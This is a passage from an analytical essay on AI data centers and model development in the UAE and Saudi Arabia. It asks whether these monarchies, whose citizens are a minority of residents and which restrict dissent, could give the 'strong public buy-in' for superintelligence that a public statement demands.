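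The UAE is also a developer in the narrow sense. In 2023, its Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per token for every weight in use, so Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the ceiling in the treaty draft. The institute then turned to smaller models, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 family has 34 billion weights.

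The center of Emirati model training has since moved to the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi. Its Institute of Foundation Models published the K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025), which reported that a model built from scratch performed nearly as well as Qwen3-235B, a larger Chinese model. The institute then worked with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras to turn K2-V2 into K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter model for step-by-step reasoning. Channel Post MEA's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2* called it "fully sovereign".

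K2 Horizon, a family of six models, followed in September 2026. The largest has about 375 billion weights but uses only 23.6 billion of them for each token, which saves computing. Multiplying those 23.6 billion by 15.1 trillion tokens and by six gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the main stage of training. A smaller model with 32 billion weights took twice as much, about 4.2 × 10²⁴, because it uses all its weights for every token and was trained on more text. Both runs exceeded the treaty draft's ceiling but were far below 10²⁶. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 could have done the largest model's run in about 17 hours.

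These models are good but not among the best. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave the largest K2 Horizon model 47 points on its Intelligence Index, 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). That same week, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 66 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap has probably grown since, because Anthropic released a stronger model in November. Newer scores aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis changed many of the tests in October.

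Other open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are probably closer to the frontier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the leading closed models as of December 3. The K2 Team names expert-level scientific reasoning as its largest model's main weakness, which is a serious gap for anyone hoping to automate research.

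The university has released K2 Horizon's weights, training data and code for anyone to use. This makes the model unusually easy for outsiders to study, but it also means the university cannot withdraw it if Emiratis later object.

Jais, the UAE's line of Arabic models, has grown from 30 billion weights in its first generation to 375 billion. The Jais Team built the newest generation by training the K2 Horizon models further on Arabic, and found the largest model competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in Arabic (*Jais 3*, 2026). The model is a real achievement for Arabic speakers, but it is still some way from AI that outperforms all humans at nearly everything.

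Saudi Arabia has done less than the UAE to train its own models. Its main model is ALLaM, which Humain took over from the state's data and AI authority. The version Humain put into its chatbot in 2025 has 34 billion weights. In September 2026, Saudi Arabia turned to the Chinese company MiniMax for an Arabic model, according to Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026). This choice, made in the same month that the UAE gave away K2 Horizon, suggests that training models at home is not a Saudi priority.

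### The turn toward applications

In July 2026, Just Security described both states as moving from training models to applying them. Saudi officials had begun to emphasize applications even before the war, and the UAE's AI minister had presented the country's expansion as measured and not running "blindly" ahead of demand. In recent deals that fit this shift, Aramco is working with IBM on AI for industry, and G42 is working with the Spanish bank Santander on banking tools.

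The case is stronger for Saudi Arabia than for the UAE. K2 Horizon came out less than two months later and improved on the UAE's best model by 30 points, so the country is unlikely to have lost interest in training. But the model's makers designed it largely for practical work such as writing software, searching the web and handling office files. The UAE seems to be training models mainly to apply them, and has so far left developing the most capable ones to its American partners.

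A shortage of chips is unlikely to keep the UAE out of that race. G42 already had approval for enough chips to train a model on K2 Horizon's scale in a day, and a US rule of July 2026 lets it buy far more. Skilled people are harder to get. According to a workforce report cited by Just Security, only about 15 percent of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 percent in the United States. Specialists educated elsewhere can leave, and a long war gives them a reason to. A lasting peace would make it easier to recruit a team for a much larger model.

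Empty data centers could also change the UAE's plans. If G42 builds the remaining 4 gigawatts of the campus and American tenants do not come, it will need another use for that capacity, and training its own frontier model would be an obvious one.

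## What public support could mean where rulers are not elected

If Abu Dhabi ever used its spare capacity to build superintelligence itself, the Statement would require it to have "strong public buy-in" first, as it does of OpenAI. "Buy-in" could mean at least four things. Most people may favor superintelligence, and would say so in private. The public may have authorized it, by a vote or through representatives it can replace. The public may merely acquiesce, meaning that nobody resists. Or officials may have consulted the public before deciding, in a way that could have changed the decision.

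Public approval, authorization, acquiescence and influence over a project often occur without one another. A town may be delighted with a bridge nobody asked it about, and a parliament can authorize a nuclear plant most voters dislike. People who stopped complaining years ago acquiesce in a great deal they neither like nor agreed to. A public inquiry may get a new road moved half a mile without winning over anyone who will live beside it.

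Authorization fits the Statement best, because the public-support condition exists to lift a ban, and lifting a ban means giving permission. The Future of Life Institute relies on polls, which suggests that it has attitudes in mind, but an attitude alone is not permission. A man may be willing to lend his car, but a neighbor who takes it without asking does not have his permission. Consultation is a weaker substitute for authorization, and acquiescence fits worst, because the Statement does not treat silence as consent.

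### The Emirati councils

The highest authority in the UAE is the Federal Supreme Council, made up of the hereditary rulers of the seven emirates. Under the 1971 constitution, it sets general policy, ratifies federal laws and chooses the president from its members. Important decisions need five of the seven votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. This gives the smaller emirates some say, but the public did not elect any of the seven rulers and cannot remove them. The constitution also leaves land and natural resources to each emirate, so Abu Dhabi probably did not need the other rulers' votes to set aside a site for the campus.

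The UAE's closest equivalent to a parliament is the Federal National Council (FNC), which the government's *The Federal National Council* calls "the consultative council". The rulers appoint 20 of its 40 members, and an electoral college elects the rest. International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature* classes this as "no direct elections" because the rulers also select the voters. The college grew from fewer than 7,000 people for the first election in 2006 to about 399,000 in 2023. Turnout in 2023 was 44 percent, nine points higher than in 2019, according to MDWiki's *2023 Emirati parliamentary elections*. About 175,000 people therefore elected half the council in a country of more than ten million, most of them foreigners. The UAE bans political parties, so candidates run as individuals and voters cannot choose between programs.

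Federal bills go to the FNC, which may amend or reject them, but the president and the Supreme Council can enact a bill over its objections. Members may also discuss any general matter of federal business unless the cabinet tells them that doing so would harm the country's highest interests. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, says the FNC lacks "legislative powers or decisive influence" but credits it with an important role in uniting the emirates as one nation. The UAE government presents the mix of elected and appointed members as a sign of "mutual trust between the rulers and the citizens". The preamble to the constitution promises gradual progress toward a full representative democracy, but after more than fifty years the country is still at an early stage.

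Even a weak council could have debated the campus, and its members have discussed AI. On December 4, 2024, they questioned government policy with the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, present. According to Aletihad's *FNC adopts recommendations on AI* (2024), they recommended a review of the laws on technology and data protection. The proposals came from a report by the council's technology and energy committee, and Middle East AI News' *UAE FNC approves AI recommendations* described their aim as balancing rapid development against governance. But this discussion took place five months before the presidents unveiled the campus.

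The FNC does not appear to have debated the campus since. It met on June 25, 2025, about six weeks after the unveiling, but the AI minister is not among the government representatives listed in the Ministry of Federal National Council Affairs' *Federal National Council Session No. 13* (2025). When the next session opened that November, the Speaker counted AI among the year's achievements, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid opens 3rd ordinary session of 18th legislative chapter*. In June 2026 the council sent a delegation to a forum in Morocco, where it called for more investment in AI, according to Sharjah 24's *FNC calls for increased investment in AI at Marrakech Forum* (2026). In September, Al Bayan's *أعضاء في «الوطني»: الإمارات تمضي بثقة نحو صدارة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) quoted five members on a plan to run government services with AI agents. All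 five praised the plan, and one said that first place was a way of working, not just a slogan. Committees may have raised doubts in private, but this does little to represent the public if people never hear about it.

Senior officials handle AI policy elsewhere. A Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, chaired by the president's brother Sheikh Mansour, reviews how ready the ministries are for AI agents, according to Sharjah 24's *Mansour bin Zayed chairs AI Council meeting in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In November 2025 the president attended a session on national AI strategy, where Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, gave the opening remarks, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President attends artificial intelligence session alongside ministers, officials* (2025). Abu Dhabi has plenty of consultation, but on AI it seems to take place mostly among people already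 committed to the project.

### The Saudi king, his council and his petitioners

King Fahd issued Saudi Arabia's Basic Law of Governance by royal order in 1992. In the English text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, Article 7 traces the state's authority to the Quran and the Sunnah, the recorded practice of the Prophet Muhammad, rather than to the public. Article 8 bases government on justice, equality and *shura*, or consultation. The ruler therefore has a duty to seek advice, but the law does not require him to follow it.

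Saudi citizens take part in one act that looks like consent. Under Article 6 of the country's Basic Law, they pledge allegiance to the king in the *bay'a*, a ceremony that goes back to the first Muslim community. When Mohammed bin Salman became crown prince in 2017, state media reported that 31 of the 34 members of the royal family's Allegiance Council had approved, and citizens lined up to pledge their loyalty. Many Muslim jurists have treated the pledge as a contract in which the ruler owes his people justice and government under Islamic law, and on that view it resembles an authorization.

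But the pledge authorizes a person, not any particular policy, and a pledge made in 2017 could hardly cover a technology that few people had then heard of. The Basic Law describes it as a promise of obedience "in times of hardship and ease", or, in the Constitute Project's version, *Saudi Arabia 1992 (rev. 2013)*, on the principle that "hearing is obeying". Voters in a democracy also hand over power without knowing every use a government will make of it, but they can reconsider after a few years. A Saudi who has pledged allegiance has no regular occasion to withdraw it.

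Article 8 might bring to mind the Shura Council, whose 150 members the king appoints for four-year terms. It reviews draft laws and the annual reports of government agencies. Its resolutions go to the king, who decides when the council and the cabinet disagree. Al-Madina's *إنجازات مجلس الشورى خلال السنة الثانية من الدورة التاسعة* reprinted a state news agency account of the council's work in the year to September 2026. Members held 46 sessions, spoke 1,461 times and passed 555 resolutions in a little over 96 hours of debate. That is about ten minutes of open debate per resolution, although the committees also met 376 times.

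Council members do criticize the administration. In a session reported by Okaz, Aisha Areeshi complained that overlapping agencies on the Red Sea coast were duplicating one another's work, and the council told the national waste center to hand over accurate data. In a resolution on AI from the same session, the council urged the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority to develop the market, issue licenses faster and find a way to combat deepfakes. In a later session, according to Okaz, the council took up the digital infrastructure that government services need for AI agents. As reported, neither resolution dealt with Humain, its data centers or whether the kingdom should host them. The council seems to treat the direction of policy as settled and to focus on how well officials carry it out.

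In Asharq Al-Awsat's *King's Speech Sets Roadmap, Saudi Shura Chief Says*, the speaker of the Shura Council called it "a key partner in the state" and the king's annual address "a program of action" that guides its debates. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's office sets the program on AI. The cabinet named 2026 the Year of AI, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia designates 2026 as the Year of AI*. The crown prince heads that cabinet and chairs both the data and AI authority and Humain, so any council member who questioned the data centers would be questioning him.

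Saudis can also approach their rulers directly. Article 43 of the Basic Law, which Gulf Research Center's *Saudi Arabia* summarizes, opens the councils held by the king and the crown prince to citizens and to anyone with a grievance. This is probably a good way to settle a land dispute or get a relative into a hospital. It has worked less well for changing how the country is governed. In January 2003 about a hundred Saudis petitioned Abdullah, then crown prince, for an elected parliament, and he received some of them politely. The following year the police arrested about a dozen reformers, and a court sentenced three of them to six to nine years in prison. Abdullah pardoned them after he became king. The kingdom has held elections for municipal councils, most recently in 2015, but never for a national body.

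### The argument from silence

Since neither public has authorized the data centers, anyone who wants to claim its support has to rely on attitudes, which are a matter for surveys, or on the fact that hardly anyone has protested. The argument from silence runs roughly as follows:

1. People in the two countries know about the data centers.
2. Those who object could say so.
3. Almost nobody has objected.
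4. People who could object to something and do not have accepted it.
5. Accepting the data centers means accepting whatever developers build with them.

If all five claims are true, the Emirati and Saudi publics have already agreed to superintelligence. The lack of protest is the easiest claim to accept, because neither country has seen a visible campaign against the data centers.

The idea that people accept what they do not oppose is old. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke used tacit consent to explain why people who had never sworn an oath to a government should obey it. He argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, even by "barely travelling freely on the highway", agrees to obey its laws. But this does not show that people accept everything they do not oppose. A traveler who agrees to obey the law while he is on the highway has not endorsed the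 road, let alone everything that other people carry along it. Locke also thought that such a person could end the agreement by leaving.

David Hume attacked that last point in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board, since he "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her".

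The comparison fits some people in the Gulf better than others. Many Emiratis are well off, speak English and could live abroad, so they are not much like Hume's peasants. With superintelligence, however, even the rich are in the sleeping man's position. An Emirati who dislikes the country's traffic laws can move to London, but superintelligence would affect London too. Even if being free to leave makes staying a form of tacit consent to ordinary laws, it cannot make staying a form of consent to superintelligence.

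Silence sometimes amounts to consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), gave the example of a chairman who proposes a new time for a meeting and asks if anyone objects. If nobody speaks, they have agreed. According to Simmons, their silence counts as consent because everyone knows that the chairman is asking for it and how long they have to reply. Objecting is also easy, and nobody will suffer badly for it. The Gulf data centers do not meet the first of these conditions, because no official has asked for consent.

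### What valid consent would need

Whether people consent by speaking or by staying silent, their consent is meaningful only if they know what they are agreeing to, are free to refuse, and can affect the decision by refusing.

The two governments have publicized some facts about their data centers and withheld others. Newspaper readers in Abu Dhabi have heard about the campus's 5 gigawatts and its American partners, and a diligent reader could also find Zanon's figure for the electricity it may need. Its location is harder to find, and the war has given officials a good reason to keep it that way. *UAE minister* (Stan, 2026) reported that the software company Salesforce lost both of its Emirati data centers on the first day of the war, and that Al Olama now says the country will stop advertising where such sites are. Secrecy may protect the people who live near these sites, but it also keeps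 them from objecting to living beside a military target.

The purpose of the data centers matters more for the public-support condition. OpenAI and its partners promised Emiratis better services and ChatGPT for the whole country, but they did not ask anyone to approve superintelligence. A person can welcome those services and still be horrified by superintelligence, so accepting the data centers does not mean accepting everything built with them.

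A refusal would also have little effect. The FNC cannot block a project, and the Saudi king may set aside any resolution of the Shura Council. Even a ruler who respected the refusal could decide only what happens in his own country, since OpenAI could continue elsewhere.

### What objecting can cost

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have laws restricting criticism that are broad enough to cover a complaint about a data center. The weakest part of the argument from silence is therefore its claim that objectors could speak up if they wanted to.

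The UAE's 2021 cybercrime law punishes anyone who spreads false news or rumors online with at least a year in prison. The minimum rises to two years if the post stirs up opinion against the authorities or appears during a crisis. A resident who posted, wrongly, that a drone had damaged the Stargate site in the spring of 2026 could have fallen under the heavier penalty. The same law punishes calls for unlicensed demonstrations. Saudi Arabia's Interior Ministry banned all demonstrations in March 2011. The country's 2017 counterterrorism law allows five to ten years in prison for portraying the king or crown prince in a way that brings religion or justice into disrepute. The crown prince chairs Humain, so harsh critics of the company could risk prosecution under that law.

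Courts in both countries have applied such laws severely. In March 2011, 133 Emiratis signed a petition asking the president for a fully elected FNC with real legislative powers. Within weeks the police arrested five activists, including the engineer and blogger Ahmed Mansoor. In 2013 a mass trial of 94 government critics, some of whom had signed the petition, ended in 69 convictions. In 2018 a court sentenced Mansoor to ten years in prison for posts that it said insulted the country's leaders. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court convicted more than fifty people, many of them already in prison, in another mass trial. It sentenced 43 of them to life and added fifteen years to Mansoor's term. The government called the defendants members of a terrorist organization linked to the Muslim Brotherhood, while human rights groups and UN experts called them peaceful dissidents.

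Foreign residents face the same risk. That same month, a court in Abu Dhabi sentenced 57 Bangladeshis to between ten years and life in prison for gathering in the street to protest against the government of Bangladesh. They were sentenced within days of the protests, although they had not criticized the UAE. The UAE's president pardoned them in September.

Saudi sentences for online speech have varied widely. Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at Leeds who had posted in support of jailed activists, was first sentenced to six years in prison. An appeals court raised this to 34, and later rulings reduced it to four before her release in February 2025. Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher with a handful of followers, was sentenced to death in 2023 for his posts and videos, but a court reduced the sentence to 30 years in prison the next year. In June 2025 the kingdom executed the journalist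 Turki al-Jasser for treason and terrorism. Human rights groups believe his real offense was an anonymous account that accused royals of corruption. This unpredictability probably silences more people than a fixed penalty would, because nobody can tell in advance how severely a remark will be punished.

Neither state is known to have prosecuted anyone for opposing an AI data center. One Saudi case that comes fairly close is that of the economist Essam al-Zamil, who publicly doubted the valuation the government wanted for Aramco, now a part owner of Humain. The authorities arrested him in September 2017, and a court later sentenced him to fifteen years in prison. The charges concerned the Muslim Brotherhood and contacts with foreign diplomats, so the link between his comments on Aramco and his arrest is an inference, though other economists have probably drawn it too.

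In the other case, the state moved members of the Howeitat tribe off their land to make room for Neom, the development that includes the Oxagon data center site. In April 2020 Abdul Rahim al-Howeiti filmed himself refusing to leave, and security forces killed him the same day. The authorities said he had fired first. In 2022 a court sentenced three other members of the tribe to death on terrorism charges, which UN experts linked to their resistance to the evictions. Their villages were in another part of Neom and the dispute had nothing to do with AI, but anyone asked to make way for a data center there would remember it.

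Most Emiratis and Saudis may well be proud of the data centers. But an observer would expect silence whether they supported or opposed the projects, so silence is not evidence of support.

### The defenders' case

Supporters of the two monarchies argue that a government earns its authority by what it does for people, and that these two have done a great deal. Neither state taxes wages, and both provide citizens with free health care and schooling. The UAE turned a poor coast into one of the richest countries in the world within a lifetime. The share of Saudi women who work or are looking for work has roughly doubled since 2017, and unemployment among Saudi citizens fell from more than 12 percent to about 7 by the end of 2024. Arab News' *King Salman reaffirms Saudi economy’s strength, resilience* (2025) presents consultation as a founding principle of the kingdom and the economic results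 as proof that the system works.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called this output legitimacy, or government for the people, as distinct from government by the people. Hume would have had some sympathy with it. He denied that subjects had consented to their rulers, but he thought they still owed obedience because society cannot survive without government. He also thought that most governments in history had no better basis than this.

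The defenders can also argue that central control has worked for AI. Alexander argues that it helped the Gulf states see the technology's potential sooner than most countries, and notes that Kuwait, with similar resources, had no national AI strategy until 2024. Kuwait also had the region's most powerful elected parliament until its emir suspended it that May, a comparison that admirers of the Emirati model like to make. Alexander attributes the difference to how closely the leaders followed AI. He also warns that relying on a few officials and royals can lead to wasted capital or sudden policy reversals. Still, he expects AI to benefit the Gulf economies more clearly than most, partly because it can replace low-skilled foreign workers rather than citizens. If he is right, citizens have good reasons to support the data centers without any pressure from the state.

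The defenders also argue that consultation does not require a parliament. Gulf rulers have long held a *majlis*, an open reception where people bring requests and complaints, and a good ruler is supposed to learn from them what the public will accept. Before oil, a sheikh had reason to listen because he depended on the taxes and fighting men of tribes who could move away. In 1833 a large group left Abu Dhabi and took over Dubai, where their descendants still rule. Oil money has since freed rulers from that dependence, and modern borders make it difficult for a whole community to leave, so the custom survives but rulers face much less pressure to listen.

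In international surveys, trust in both governments is also high, often higher than in Western democracies. The Statement's condition is unmet in the United States too, so defenders can fairly ask why a trusted monarch should need a referendum when Americans never voted on OpenAI's data centers in Texas. But Americans can vote out the officials who approve a data center, sue its builders or march against it, and local opposition has stopped or delayed a number of projects there. Emiratis and Saudis have no comparable way to influence decisions about projects they dislike.

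The larger problem with the defenders' case is that people judge a government by its results, which they can see only afterward, while the Statement calls for support before anyone builds superintelligence. If a new port loses money, the ruler can close it and his subjects can think less of him, but superintelligence may be impossible to undo. Fifty years of good roads and hospitals are a reason to trust a ruler with the next hospital, but they are little evidence of his judgment on a technology that nobody has ever managed. Trusting a government is also different from approving a plan that it has not explained.

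Consultation is the meaning of "public support" that these states could most easily satisfy without changing their form of government. The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus would be a natural place to start, since it could affect people across the country. The FNC can discuss it unless the cabinet objects. A public debate attended by the AI minister would be modest evidence of consultation if members could object safely and their objections changed the plan. But the debate would be about where to put buildings, so the government could not claim support for superintelligence without asking people about that too.

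## Whose support would count: citizens, foreign residents and people abroad

Even a frank debate in the FNC, the UAE's consultative council, would include only representatives of Emirati citizens, who are a small minority of the country's residents. The UAE had 12.06 million residents in 2025, according to official figures in Ata's *UAE population tops 12 million*. The government breaks that total down by sex but does not publish the number of citizens.

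The best available estimate of the number of Emiratis comes from GLMM, a program that collects data on Gulf migration. GLMM's *UAE- A methodology for estimating the Emirati and non-Emirati populations (2010-2022)* starts from the last official figure, 962,348 in 2010, then adds each year's Emirati births and subtracts deaths. That gives 1.33 million by mid-2022. If growth continued at about 28,000 a year, the number reached roughly 1.42 million in 2025, or just under 12 percent of residents. The method leaves out emigration and new citizens, and the 2010 figure was itself a projection from an older census. But even an error of 200,000 people would change the share by less than two percentage points.

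A bare majority of Emirati citizens would therefore be about 710,000 people, or one resident in 17. Half of the 2023 electoral college, the smaller group of citizens who can vote, was about one resident in 54.

Saudi Arabia's population is more evenly split between citizens and foreigners than the UAE's, but foreigners still outnumber citizens among people aged 20 and over. In 2024 the country had 19.6 million citizens and 15.7 million foreigners, so 44 percent of residents were foreign, according to the Gulf Research Center. Many Saudis are children, while most foreigners came to work. GLMM's *Saudi Arabia population by nationality Saudi non Saudi sex and age group* gives about 11.1 million Saudis and 14.0 million foreigners aged 20 and over. Foreigners also held 77 percent of jobs in mid-2025, according to Argaam's *Saudi workforce rises to 18.2M in Q2 2025*.

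Citizens are a minority of adults in both countries, and foreign residents cannot vote in either. Most people in the UAE could oppose a data center even if every Emirati favored it.

### Three rules for drawing the boundary

A vote cannot settle who belongs to a public, because someone must first decide who may vote. Political philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding this, and three of them lead to very different answers in the Gulf.

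Under the membership rule, citizens decide. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that many theories of democracy take this rule for granted and assume a fixed set of citizens living in a fixed territory. The rule is easy to apply, and both states have used it for the few elections they have held. The main objection is that it accepts the list of citizens as given, and in the Gulf the rulers control that list. Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), argued that a community may choose whom to admit, but may not bring in workers and then permanently deny them citizenship. He regarded citizens who ruled over such workers as tyrants, however democratic they were among themselves.

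Under the subjection rule, everyone who lives under a state's coercive law decides. Robert Dahl defended a version of it in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He would include all adults subject to the laws except "transients" and people with a proven mental incapacity. Gulf governments could try to class nearly all their foreign workers as transients, since these workers enter on temporary permits, but the term fits some of them badly. L'Orient Today's *Migrant workers bear brunt of Iran attacks in Gulf* describes a man named Ali, killed in the war, who had spent nearly three decades in the UAE.

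The usual objection to the subjection rule, which Goodin (2007) raises in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, is that a country's laws also bind some foreigners abroad, who would then need a vote as well. American export rules, for example, limit what G42 may do with its chips, although Emiratis do not vote in elections for Congress.

The affected-interests rule gives a say to everyone whose life a decision affects. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that democracy is meant to give people some control over whatever will shape their lives. He also notes that the rule often conflicts with the usual practice of including people by citizenship and territory.

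Goodin argued that this rule covers far more people than it seems to. The natural version includes only people whom a decision actually affects, but who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Suppose Fujairah held a vote on whether to put a data center inside a mountain. The project would change the lives of the villagers below, but under this version they should have a vote only if the project is approved, so nobody could draw up the list of voters until after the count. Goodin concluded that the rule must include anyone whom any possible decision might affect. Since a public can in principle decide almost anything, that means nearly everyone on earth.

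*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that the only coherent reading of the principle includes everyone, and objects to the principle for that reason. People wanted it to draw boundaries between publics, which a rule that always includes everyone cannot do. That is a serious problem for deciding who should vote on a town's bus routes, but it matters less for superintelligence, where "everyone" may be the right answer.

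### How the rules sort four groups

The table applies each rule to a decision by the UAE or Saudi Arabia to host a data center.

| Group | Membership | Subjection | Affected interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens of the host state | Included | Included | Included |
| Migrant workers who build and staff the sites | Excluded | Included, unless they count as transients | Included |
| People abroad who use the service | Excluded | Mostly excluded | Included |
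| Americans whose companies train models there | Excluded, but they vote on American policy | Excluded, but American law governs the companies | Included |

People abroad have a larger part in the plans than the table might suggest. Those living within 2,000 miles of the UAE outnumber Emirati citizens by almost 3,000 to one. In January 2026, Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, said he wanted to give other countries "sovereign options" for training and adjusting their own models, according to The National's *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than 30bn AI minister says* (2026). A foreign government that accepted could negotiate terms for its people, but someone using ChatGPT in Karachi would have no such representative and might not know that the answers came from Abu Dhabi. If the UAE stored that person's data, Emirati law could also apply to it, which gives them a small claim even under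 the subjection rule.

Under the membership rule, American voters have more influence over what happens inside Abu Dhabi's data centers than Emiratis do, because Americans elect the government that regulates OpenAI. This should trouble anyone who defends the rule on the grounds that it protects self-government.

### Consent to a site

The right rule depends on what people are being asked to accept. Whether a data center should be allowed in a particular place mostly concerns people nearby. Whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence is a separate question.

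Electricity is the largest ordinary burden in the UAE, where the full campus could use a quarter as much as the whole country does now. The burden would be smaller in Saudi Arabia, which used 358 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to DataSaudi, the government's statistics portal. Humain plans to build more than 6 gigawatts of data centers in the longer run, and 6 gigawatts running at full power all year would add about 53 terawatt-hours, or 15 percent. The first 100 megawatts at Oxagon would add a quarter of one percent.

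How much water a data center uses depends on its cooling system. A common estimate for evaporative cooling is 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, though closed systems can use far less. At that rate, 6 gigawatts would need about 95 million cubic meters a year, or 2.6 percent of the water Saudi Arabia consumed in 2023. Data centers need very little of the land in either country, but that doesn't much help anyone the state moves to make room for them.

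Citizens and foreign residents both bear these burdens, since they share the same grid and desalinated water. An Emirati in Dubai has no obviously better claim to be asked about a power plant in Abu Dhabi than an Indian accountant who lives beside it. The subjection rule is a reasonable default for deciding whose consent a site needs, with extra weight for people who live nearby.

Since the strikes of 2026, physical danger has become the most serious local harm, and it may also be the one that falls most heavily on migrant workers. Semafor's *Foreign workers in the Gulf bearing brunt of Iran strikes* (2026) reported that only one of the first nine civilians killed across the region was a Gulf citizen. By May, an advocacy coalition had counted at least 24 foreign workers killed in the Gulf, according to The Journal's *Iran war has put foreign workers in the Gulf at greater risk*. The coalition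 said that few had access to bomb shelters.

The death counts alone are weaker evidence of unequal danger than they seem. Four of the first nine deaths were in the UAE, and Middle East Eye's *If I don't work I go hungry* reported early in the war that every civilian casualty there had been a migrant worker. But if 88 percent of UAE residents are foreign, four residents chosen at random would all be foreign about 60 percent of the time.

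The kind of work migrants do is better evidence. *Migrant workers disproportionately impacted by the strikes in the Gulf* (2026), by the human rights group ADHRB, notes that migrants often work near military targets, in refineries, oil depots and ports, and that many of their jobs continue in a crisis. Saleh Ahmed, a Bangladeshi who drove a water tanker in Ajman, died when debris from an attack pierced his cab.

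The Stargate UAE site combines these risks, with thousands of builders working near an air base that Iran has attacked. State-backed companies kept building through the war after taking steps to protect their workers, according to people quoted in Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The newspaper's sources did not describe those steps. The decision to continue affected these workers' safety, and there is no sign that anyone asked them about it.

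They would have had trouble answering freely. Gulf governments ban trade unions, close them to migrants or restrict them so tightly that they are useless, according to Human Rights Watch's *Gulf States* (2026). Workers in several Gulf countries told the organization that police checked phones at random for pictures of attacks. One worker in the UAE said his employer had told him to delete all his photos and videos before he went on vacation. Some interviewees thought certain restrictions helped to prevent panic. Even so, a builder who filmed damage at his workplace to show it was unsafe would be taking a considerable risk.

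By comparison, around 700 union tradespeople at a Stargate site in Michigan are to work under a project labor agreement, a contract that unions negotiate with the builder (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*). The agreement gives these workers someone to complain to who cannot have them deported, though it gives them no veto over what OpenAI trains.

### Whether staying amounts to consent

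Someone might argue that foreign workers accept the conditions by staying, even without a vote, because they chose to come and can go home. This argument is stronger for foreigners than for citizens in one respect, because foreigners have another country that must take them back.

Foreign residents' freedom to leave depends partly on sponsorship, known in Arabic as *kafala*, which ties a foreigner's legal residence and job to a sponsor, usually the employer. *The Kafala System and Migrant Workers' Rights in the Gulf Countries* (Gulf Centre for Human Rights, 2026) describes employers as having significant control over whether workers can enter the country, stay, change jobs or leave. The rules vary by country and have changed. Since 2021, Saudi Arabia has let many workers leave without their employer's permission, but the reform excluded domestic workers. The UAE generally doesn't require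 an exit permit. The International Labour Organization, the UN's labor agency, opposes any rule requiring workers to get an employer's consent to change jobs, renew a permit or go home.

For many workers, debt is now a bigger obstacle to leaving than the law. A chef in Abu Dhabi told researchers for Human Rights Watch's *Gulf countries conflict hardships leave migrants in limbo* (2026) that Nepalis take out loans to pay the equivalent of $2,000 to $2,700 for jobs like his. A worker who leaves early still owes the money but no longer has the wage to repay it. The war also made leaving more expensive. One worker on unpaid leave said his employer was encouraging staff to go home but would not pay for the ticket, while fares were extremely high.

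Population figures partly support the other side. Dubai lost 61,000 residents at the height of the war, between 1 and 2 percent of its population, but by August it had 157,000 more than at the start of the year (Christou, 2026, *Dubai population rebounds after dropping by 61,000 at height of Iran war*). People who arrived after the strikes knew about the danger, and it would be condescending to treat them all as victims. A software engineer who moved to Dubai that summer with savings and a choice of job offers probably accepted the risk of living there.

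But the same number can include an indebted laborer with nowhere better to earn a living. Gulf Times' *'No other option'* (2026), an AFP report from late August, found that foreign workers had largely stayed put, and its headline suggests they lacked alternatives. A net increase in population counts both the engineer and the laborer, so it is weak evidence of how many people stayed willingly.

The freedom to stay is also limited. In *Pakistani workers say their faith cost them their jobs in the UAE*, Hadid (2026) reports that Shia Muslims from Pakistan said the UAE deported them shortly after the war with Iran began. If a government can remove residents it distrusts, it partly selects who remains. This is also a problem for the subjection rule, because a state that asked all its residents for permission could first deport those most likely to refuse.

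Staying therefore counts, at most, as consent to a job and its known dangers, and only for people who could afford to leave. A Nepali electrician who accepts the danger of working near an air base has not thereby agreed to what OpenAI trains on the chips he connects.

### Consent to the technology

Going home would protect that electrician from drones but not from a superintelligence that escaped human control, whichever country held the chips. So neither the people who live near a data center nor the citizens of the host state have special authority to accept that risk for everyone else. Of the three rules, only the affected-interests rule includes everyone in danger.

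If every resident of the UAE approved of the campus, that could settle whether it may stand there. But it could not provide the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement demands for the technology, and neither could the approval of every American. Opposition from UAE residents would carry more weight as a refusal of the site, because people may decline to have something built beside them without asking the rest of the world.

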